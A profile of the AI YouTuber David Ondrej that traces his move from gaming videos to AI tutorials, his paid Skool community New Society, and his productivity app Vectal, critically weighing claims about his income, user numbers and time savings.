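# David Ondrej: AI YouTuber, founder of New Society and Vectal

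## From gaming videos to an AI channel and a paid community

David Ondrej is a Czech YouTuber who makes videos about building software and businesses with AI. He previously made gaming videos. He runs New Society, a paid community for people building with AI, and founded Vectal, a productivity app that Product Hunt's *Vectal.ai* page describes as a chat agent that plans the user's day.

A paid community is an online group whose members pay a subscription for lessons, calls and discussion. New Society runs on Skool, a platform that charges group owners for a discussion feed, a place for courses and an events calendar. Much of Ondrej's teaching concerns AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as a browser or a calendar. Asked about a trip, an agent could suggest an itinerary, as a chatbot would, and also look up the trains and add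 them to the user's calendar.

### Leaving the gaming channel

Ondrej's income initially fell by 97 per cent when he switched from gaming videos to AI, from $20,000 a month to $600, according to the notes to an October 2025 interview with the YouTubers Wes Roth and Dylan Curious. Both figures are round and undated, but a fall of that kind is plausible because advertising income depends on views, and viewers who came for games had no particular reason to watch videos about AI.

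Another account of the move appears in the notes to a Skool Stories podcast episode, *This 22-year-old makes $45k/mo with AI, here’s how*, which list Ondrej's decision to quit a YouTube channel with 400,000 subscribers and "go all-in on Skool" as a topic. The notes don't name the channel or mention gaming. It was probably the gaming channel, since Ondrej kept publishing AI videos, but the two accounts share no name or date that would prove it. Either way, the 400,000 figure is for the channel he quit and doesn't measure the AI channel's audience.

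The sources do not show exactly when Ondrej's first AI video appeared, but it was before July 2024. That month, the notes to Grow With Evelyn's *Get Ahead Of 99% Of A.I. Users With These Prompts* (2024), an episode of a podcast about earning money from personal development, described him as an AI expert with a YouTube channel on agents. The sources also do not show how fast the channel grew, because neither podcast's notes include its subscriber count.

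### What the videos teach

Toksta's directory profile, *David Ondrej*, summarises four of Ondrej's videos. It gives no dates, but the products named in the videos' titles mostly show when they came out. OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. Meta released Llama 3.2, a family of freely downloadable models, on 25 September, and OpenAI released Swarm, an experimental framework for making several agents work together, in October. Ondrej's video on Llama 3.2 has "just dropped" in its title, so it presumably came out within days of the model.

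In that video, Ondrej sets up three agents to make an app. One comes up with the idea, one designs the app and one writes the code in Python. Toksta lists "Grok", the name of Elon Musk's chatbot, as the fast service that runs the models. This is very likely a slip for Groq, a chip company that runs open models at high speed.

The Swarm video applies the same division of labour to selling. One agent works out whether a prospect is worth pursuing, another answers objections and a third closes the sale. The system also uses a web search service and a loop that keeps the conversation going. In a video on o1, Ondrej works without a team of agents and builds a web app with an interactive picture of a neural network. He finishes in under 90 minutes by having the model do the hard parts. People now call this vibe coding, which means making software by describing it to an AI that writes most of the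 code.

The fourth video is about starting a business that makes AI images for companies that sell physical products. The agents help the viewer settle on an idea, pick a niche, list the next steps and plan how to get a first paying client. The viewer still has to contact that client themselves over social media.

Toksta describes several of these projects as suitable for people with little or no programming experience. Such people may well be able to follow along, but a tutorial shows only that its maker can get a chosen example to work. The profile has no evidence about whether viewers went on to build anything of their own or found the paying client.

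### "Team members" and falling behind

Ondrej argues that agents can do more than save time on coding. The idea in the Skool Stories notes is that agents will let you "build your own team members", and his videos take this quite literally by giving job titles to copies of a language model. In 2024, those agents could do a much narrower range of work than a colleague. They ran inside a script that a person had written, on a task that a person had already divided into parts.

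The hope looks much less fanciful now. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software tasks by how long a skilled person would need to do them. It has found rapid growth in the length of the tasks that leading models can complete in about half of attempts.

The Grow With Evelyn notes make two stronger claims: that Ondrej's videos show how agents raise productivity tenfold, and that he is "a firm believer" that people who don't use AI in their daily work will fall behind. The notes give no measurement for the tenfold figure, which is best read as a slogan. The claim about falling behind conflicts slightly with the videos. If someone with no experience can build a working app in an afternoon, then someone who waits a year can presumably do the same with a better model, and the early starter's lead is small. The lead would last only if skill in using AI carried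 over from one tool to the next.

Ondrej may think there is such a skill, since the same conversation also covered the importance of transferable skills. The tools don't last. For example, OpenAI replaced Swarm with a successor in March 2025, about five months after releasing it.

That turnover is also a decent argument for selling a subscription instead of a single course, because lessons about particular products constantly need replacing. People who believe that everyone must learn AI or fall behind also have an obvious reason to pay for lessons. Ondrej may sincerely believe it himself, but because he can profit from the belief, there is reason to want evidence from someone who isn't selling the lessons.

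Skool Stories asked Ondrej whether the hype around AI is real and also covered "why the smart will get smarter." Neither podcast's notes include a forecast for artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work) or any view on the dangers of AI.

### New Society and the $45,000 a month

The best-known figure about New Society appears in the title of a Skool Stories episode. According to the episode's notes, Ondrej "is making $45k per month" with the community, which would be more than twice the reported income from the gaming channel. The notes don't identify the month, and "making" could mean revenue or profit. Revenue is more likely, because subscription income is the number a community owner has readily available.

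If it is revenue, Skool's own charges take little of it. The platform has two plans, listed by the trading forum site NexusFi's *Skool* page in 2026. The cheaper costs $9 a month plus 10 per cent of what members pay, and the dearer costs $99 a month plus 2.9 per cent for processing payments. On takings of $45,000 the results are:

| Plan | Monthly fee | Percentage charge | Left for the owner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
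| $9 plan | $9 | $4,500 | $40,491 |
| $99 plan | $99 | $1,305 | $43,596 |

The more expensive plan becomes the better deal once a community takes in about $1,270 a month, so an owner at Ondrej's reported level would save money by using it. Each payment also carries a charge of about 30 cents. These are 2026 prices, and Skool's terms may have been different when Ondrej gave the interview. His costs for staff, video editing, software, refunds and tax are a much larger unknown. Depending on those, he could keep most of the $45,000 in revenue or rather little of it.

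The number of paying members would be a useful check, but neither podcast's notes give the subscription price needed to calculate it. At $50 a month, $45,000 would mean 900 paying members. At $100, it would mean 450, or roughly one for every 900 subscribers to the channel Ondrej quit. A community of a few hundred people paying every month can therefore earn more than a much larger audience watching advertisements.

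Even a public member count could be very different from the number of paying members, because Skool lets owners mix free and paid tiers. Owners can also sell annual subscriptions, which make revenue look much higher in a month when many people pay for the year than in the months after it.

The claim comes from an episode of Skool Stories, which features people who earn money on Skool. Because the programme picks guests for their success, it is a poor guide to what a typical community owner earns. Another episode, listed on Chartable as *Meet The 20 y/o YouTube Expert Who Made $57k In 30 Days*, is about the owner of a community that won the Skool Games, a contest for community owners. The notes to Ondrej's episode include a link to join New Society, and the notes to a third episode, from November 2024, open with an invitation to join Skool for free.

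It is unclear whether Skool produces the podcast. If it does, it has an obvious interest in success stories. An independent host could have a similar interest, because Skool pays people who refer new owners 40 per cent of the monthly fee for as long as the owner stays, or just under $40 a month on the $99 plan. The $45,000 figure may still be accurate, but nobody involved in publishing it had much reason to question it.

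Company accounts would be better evidence. The Grow With Evelyn notes name Ondrej as the founder of David Ondrej s.r.o., a Czech limited liability company. Such companies must file annual accounts in a public register, though small ones may leave out the profit and loss statement. The accounts would be relevant to the $45,000 only if New Society's subscription payments go through that company, and the notes don't connect the two.

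## Vectal, the AI productivity app

Vectal keeps tasks, notes, projects and a calendar in one place and adds an AI assistant that can work on them. Users can tick off tasks by hand or ask the assistant in a chat window to change the list. BestAITools' *Vectal* names Ondrej as the founder and mentions no co-founder. Toolmage's *Vectal* lists round-the-clock access to "the Dev Team" as part of the most expensive plan, so he probably had help.

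BestAITools and Toolmage are directories of AI products, and such directories can be badly wrong. Creati.ai's *Vectal AI*, for example, wrongly describes the app as a tool for analysing large datasets and lists Tableau and Microsoft Power BI as competitors. But the page's detailed price list fits the other accounts of Vectal. Directories often copy prices and plan features from a product's own site, so those details are more trustworthy than the descriptions around them.

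Vectal's launch date is uncertain. THEJO AI's *vectal.ai* gives 20 April 2025, but the page carries a warning that its text is AI-generated or comes from users, and the date may only be the day somebody added the listing. Vectal could have launched some months earlier.

It is also unclear how far Ondrej vibe coded the app. The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, who coined the term in February 2025, used it to mean accepting the AI's code more or less unread, which is stricter than the usual sense. Ondrej probably built Vectal with AI help, since Toksta notes that his tutorials use Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. But there is no figure for how much of Vectal's code AI wrote, and no evidence of how carefully anyone reviewed it. Review matters more for Vectal than for a tutorial project because a bug could lose or expose somebody's appointments.

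### What happens when a user asks for a plan

When a user types "plan my day", the assistant can draw on the tasks, notes and projects in Vectal. If the user has connected Google Calendar, Vectal also copies the day's meetings into the task list, according to Toolmage. WhichAITools' *Vectal* also lists a connection to Todoist, a to-do app. The user can type "@" and a task's name to point the assistant to it, or type a slash command to run a prompt.

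The assistant may also use stored information about the user. In BestAITools' example, someone always answers client emails on Monday mornings, so Vectal detects the habit and moves those emails up the list. WhichAITools calls the feature "context memory". A language model doesn't retain information between conversations by itself, so an app like this normally saves information about the user and sends the relevant parts to the model with each request. Neither directory explains how long Vectal keeps that information or whether the user can inspect and delete it.

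Vectal relies on other companies' models for planning. BestAITools describes a feature that picks a model for each job, such as Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet for creative planning and DeepSeek's R1 for identifying which tasks depend on others. Toolmage's later list of models includes OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5.

The assistant can then schedule blocks of focus time, update documents and send follow-ups, according to Toolmage. It can also remind the user of the next step later in the day. None of the directories explains which of these actions the user must approve. Approval hardly matters for a block of focus time, which the user can just delete, but a follow-up to a client is much harder to take back. No directory mentions a connection to the user's email account, however, so the assistant might only draft follow-ups rather than send them.

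Vectal's price list includes Google Calendar integration in the $20 Pro plan, so free users would presumably get a daily schedule that leaves out their meetings unless they typed them in.

### A to-do list, a chatbot or an agent

With an ordinary to-do list, the user does the planning. A chatbot built into the list can write a sensible plan for the day, but the user still has to move the tasks around, whereas an agent moves them itself.

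Toolmage describes Vectal as a to-do list with a built-in agent, although "agentic workflows" start with the paid Pro plan. Future Tools' *Vectal* describes something closer to a to-do list with a chatbot, in which the AI sorts and prioritises tasks and the chat is for brainstorming and assistance. That entry is undated and may describe an early version.

The $100 Ultra plan adds support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in 2024 for connecting AI programs to outside tools and data. Toolmage describes Vectal as an MCP server, meaning that other programs can use its data. A programmer working in Cursor could ask its AI for the next task on their Vectal list without leaving the editor. WhichAITools describes the reverse, with Vectal's agent using outside tools. Vectal may well support both, but the second is riskier because a mistake by the agent could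 affect more than the user's task list.

### From background agents to a daily planner

Vectal's earlier pitch went beyond planning the user's day. VideoSDK's *Vectal* describes AI agents that "work 24/7 on your tasks", and Creati.ai's price list includes a "Background Agent", which presumably kept working while the user did something else. The team announced Vectal 2.0 on Product Hunt as a complete redesign in which they "removed the bloat" and "pivoted" to a chat agent that plans the day.

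The announcement is undated, but the AI models listed for Vectal help to date the redesign. Creati.ai's list includes o3 pro, which OpenAI released in June 2025, but not GPT-5, which followed in August. Toolmage's list includes GPT-5 as well as Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of September. Toolmage added Vectal on 31 October, according to its comparison page *vectal vs rayo*. If the reminders and automatic scheduling in Toolmage's entry belong to version 2.0, the redesign probably appeared between June and October 2025, though it could be somewhat later if Toolmage has since updated the entry.

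| Plan | Creati.ai, probably summer 2025 | Toolmage, probably autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Tasks and notes, web search, limited agent access, background agent for up to two tasks | Task list, chat agent, projects, Kanban board (tasks as cards in columns) |
| Pro, $20 a month | Unlimited background agent, premium models | 40 times the free chat limit, premium models, agentic workflows, Google Calendar, web search |
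| Team, $40 a month | Team projects, admin dashboard, central billing | Not listed |
| Ultra, $100 a month | MCP, ten times higher chat limits, o3 pro and Claude 4 Opus | MCP, unlimited chat and workflows, all models, access to the developers |

The background agent and the Team plan are missing from the later list, although "agentic workflows" could be partly the old agent renamed. The prices of Pro and Ultra stayed the same. It is debatable how much of the bloat is gone, because Toolmage also lists image generation in the chat, streaks for regular use, referral rewards and a global leaderboard, which all seem to have little to do with planning a day.

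Ondrej does not explain the change in any of these sources. A new Pro subscriber asked him on Product Hunt why he had "strayed away from the plan", and the page shows no answer. Cost is one possible reason. Companies that run language models usually charge app makers by the amount of text processed, so an unlimited agent for $20 a month could easily lose money on its heaviest users. The background agent may also have had too little to do. An agent with a web search and a list of notes could not handle many items on a to-do list, such as calling the dentist or talking to a colleague. A plan for the day, by contrast, is useful to almost everyone, and the user can judge it in a minute.

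### Twenty hours a week

VideoSDK states that Vectal saves "up to 20 hours per week", and ColdIQ's *vectal.ai Review* gives the same figure without "up to". BestAITools attributes the number to Vectal. None of the three describes any measurement behind the figure.

Twenty hours is half of a normal working week. If someone spends half an hour each working day on planning, Vectal could save them two and a half hours by doing all of it. The agent would have to save the other seventeen and a half by doing the user's other work. That might be possible for someone whose job is mostly online research and routine writing, but for most people the figure isn't believable, at least with the models of 2025. The words "up to" also make the claim nearly impossible to disprove, since one very enthusiastic user could make it true.

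Asking users whether Vectal saves them time wouldn't settle the question either. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, but they had taken 19 per cent longer. Newer tools are much better, but people can still misjudge the time they save. A proper test would be to give Vectal to a random half of a group of volunteers and compare how long each half took to do similar work.

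### 53,000 users

Creati.ai, VideoSDK and BestAITools all list Vectal as having "over 53,000" users. The three directories probably got the number from one source, most likely Vectal's own marketing, so their agreement is weak evidence that it's accurate. The number almost certainly refers to sign-ups, since Vectal has a free plan that doesn't require a credit card, and a company with 53,000 paying customers would presumably advertise that instead.

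Creati.ai also lists an estimated 36,600 visits a month to the site in autumn 2025, averaging 28 seconds each. If each of the 53,000 had opened the site just once a month, it would have had at least 53,000 monthly visits. People who plan their day with an app open it far more often. If each person visited once on each of 20 working days a month, 36,600 visits would come from about 1,800 people.

This check is rough because it would miss people who use a phone app, and traffic estimates for small sites are poor. Creati.ai puts 64 per cent of Vectal's desktop visitors in the United States and 3 per cent in Austria, while Toolmage puts 10 per cent in the United States and 63 per cent in Austria. The estimates may cover different periods, but the audience is unlikely to have changed that much so quickly. Even so, regular users were probably a small fraction of 53,000.

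### The "million dollar startup"

The October 2025 interview with Wes Roth and Dylan Curious includes the words "million dollar startup" in its title. The show notes call Ondrej's company "Vector AI", almost certainly a mistake for Vectal. BestAITools connects Ondrej with Vectal by name, and the Product Hunt commenter addressed the question about Vectal to his account. The name is also easy to get wrong, since Creati.ai lists "vetal ai" among the search terms for Vectal's site.

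The $1 million could be a year's revenue, a valuation or just a figure chosen to attract attention. To earn that much in a year, Vectal would need about 4,170 people paying $20 a month, or 8 per cent of 53,000. That would be a high share for an app with a free plan, where a few per cent is more usual. If Pro customers all paid by the year, Vectal would need about 5,560 of them, because Creati.ai lists a $60 discount for annual billing, which brings the price down to $180. On the Ultra plan, 833 people paying $100 a month would be enough.

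The traffic estimate is hard to reconcile with a million in revenue from Pro subscriptions alone. If 4,170 subscribers each opened the site on 20 days a month, they would make about 83,000 visits, more than twice the estimated total. The estimate could still be consistent with a million in revenue if many customers had Ultra subscriptions or if customers rarely logged in.

A valuation of $1 million would be much easier to reach. If an investor valued Vectal at five times annual revenue, it would need only $200,000 a year, or about 830 Pro subscribers. However, none of the directories lists an investor. Without accounts or an explanation from Ondrej, the phrase is best treated as an unverified claim.

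### Reviews and current status

Independent opinion of Vectal is scarce. On Product Hunt, one person who had used it for about four months called it the "perfect tool" for organising tasks and notes, and another, a new Pro subscriber, liked it so far. These comments are limited evidence because both people were interested enough to comment on the launch, and the page has 25 followers. Ratings elsewhere are even weaker evidence, such as Creati.ai's score of five out of five from zero reviews.

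A BestAITools reviewer found Vectal too complex for someone who only wants a simple list and more expensive than Todoist. The reviewer also praised its analysis of working habits, which had flagged a bottleneck in one of their projects. ColdIQ rates the setup as "advanced" and warns that adapting the workflows to a team may take a few hours.

The most recent dated description of Vectal is from WhichAITools, which last checked its entry on 30 January 2026. Vectal then still had a free plan with usage limits, paid Pro and Ultra plans, and connections to Todoist, Google Calendar and MCP. The entry gives no prices, so the $20 and $100 figures date from 2025. It lists GPT-5 and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet" among the models, but the second is probably a mistake for Sonnet 4.5.

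The January entry is weak evidence about Vectal's features in late 2026, or even about whether it is still running, because an AI app can change a lot in ten months, as Vectal's redesign shows. A product directory also wouldn't show whether Ondrej has started another company since.
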